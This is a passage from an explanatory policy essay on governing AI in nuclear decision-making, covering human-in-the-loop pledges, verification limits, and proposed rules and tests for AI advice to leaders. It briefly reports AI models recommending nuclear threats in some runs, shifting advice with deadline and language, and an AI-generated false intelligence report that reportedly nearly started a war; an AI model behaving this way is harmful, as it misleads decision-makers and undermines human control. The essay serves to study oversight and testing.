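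A broader promise would have to cover the steps before the decision. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further than the statement with China because it promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions (SIPRI, 2026). The word "informing" could cover early warning and intelligence, but a person who only passes on a machine's assessment would still count as being in the loop. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that states have not yet defined which actions must remain under human oversight.

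Verification is also difficult. Satellites can photograph silos, but they can't show whether a person makes a decision. That depends on software and procedures, which governments would not show an enemy and could change in secret. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* still recommends a formal commitment, ideally a binding agreement.

Perry World House is fairly optimistic about agreements on AI. It argues that an agreement could stay relevant for years because militaries adopt AI slowly, and the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of AI progress. It adds that much military AI has commercial origins, so some testing standards are already public and governments could refer to them in an agreement. This second argument supports agreements on testing better than agreements on launch procedures, which have no commercial equivalent.

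Even an unverifiable pledge has some value. An officer who objects to an automated launch system can cite it, and a government that never wanted such a system gives up almost nothing by making the pledge. It would do harm mainly if leaders thought it had solved the problem.

### Rules for AI advice

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests that leaders should, at a minimum, know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The danger of falling short of this standard may already be real. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. This claim is brief and secondhand, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

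To challenge an AI assessment, a leader needs evidence that the same software has not processed. A second language model that reads the same reports is a weak check because it can repeat their errors, just as extra screens fed by one faulty chip could not confirm a warning in 1980. An analyst who returns to the original photographs is a better check, but a slower one. A military could require this kind of independent check for any AI assessment that would raise nuclear alert levels, and let officers skip it when the assessment suggests lowering them.

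Displaying the uncertainty in a model's advice is harder than printing a percentage. Staff could ask a model the same question 20 times and report how many answers favored each option. If the model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time, between one and eight of the 20 answers would almost always recommend it, so the president would at least see that the advice was divided. But the count measures only the model's consistency, and a model could give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

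A rule could also require every list of options to include a way to de-escalate, with the orders or messages needed to carry it out. Without those details, staff might satisfy the rule with one vague line about diplomacy, which would make the attack plans beside it look more serious. A useful entry might be a draft message to the enemy, an offer with conditions, or a plan for keeping forces safe while the president waits. Critics could reasonably object that such a rule pushes presidents toward concessions, but the president could still reject the option, and the rule could also require a forceful alternative.

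More options also take longer to explain. If a president has ten minutes and each option takes 90 seconds to explain, three options leave five and a half minutes to think, and six leave one minute. The staff could therefore prepare and discuss the longer list before a crisis becomes acute, then show the president three or four options of different kinds. They should keep the full list at hand, because whoever shortens it strongly influences the decision.

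Before a government uses a model for any of this, it could test the model by varying the deadline, wording and language while keeping the facts the same. GPT-5.2's behavior in games with a deadline and the effect of language on Claude's advice are good reasons to do so. Asking each question ten times across 50 scenarios, four deadlines, five wordings and three languages would produce 30,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number collected for the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark.

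Good test results would give only limited reassurance. If a model never recommended nuclear use in 3,000 independent trials, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate of such recommendations is below about 1 in 1,000. But repeated answers to the same question are not independent trials, and a real crisis may be unlike any of the scenarios tested.

These rules are mostly proposals too. Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He did not say whether that would include models that advise on nuclear weapons. Testers would first need to write concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that such scenarios are still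 lacking.
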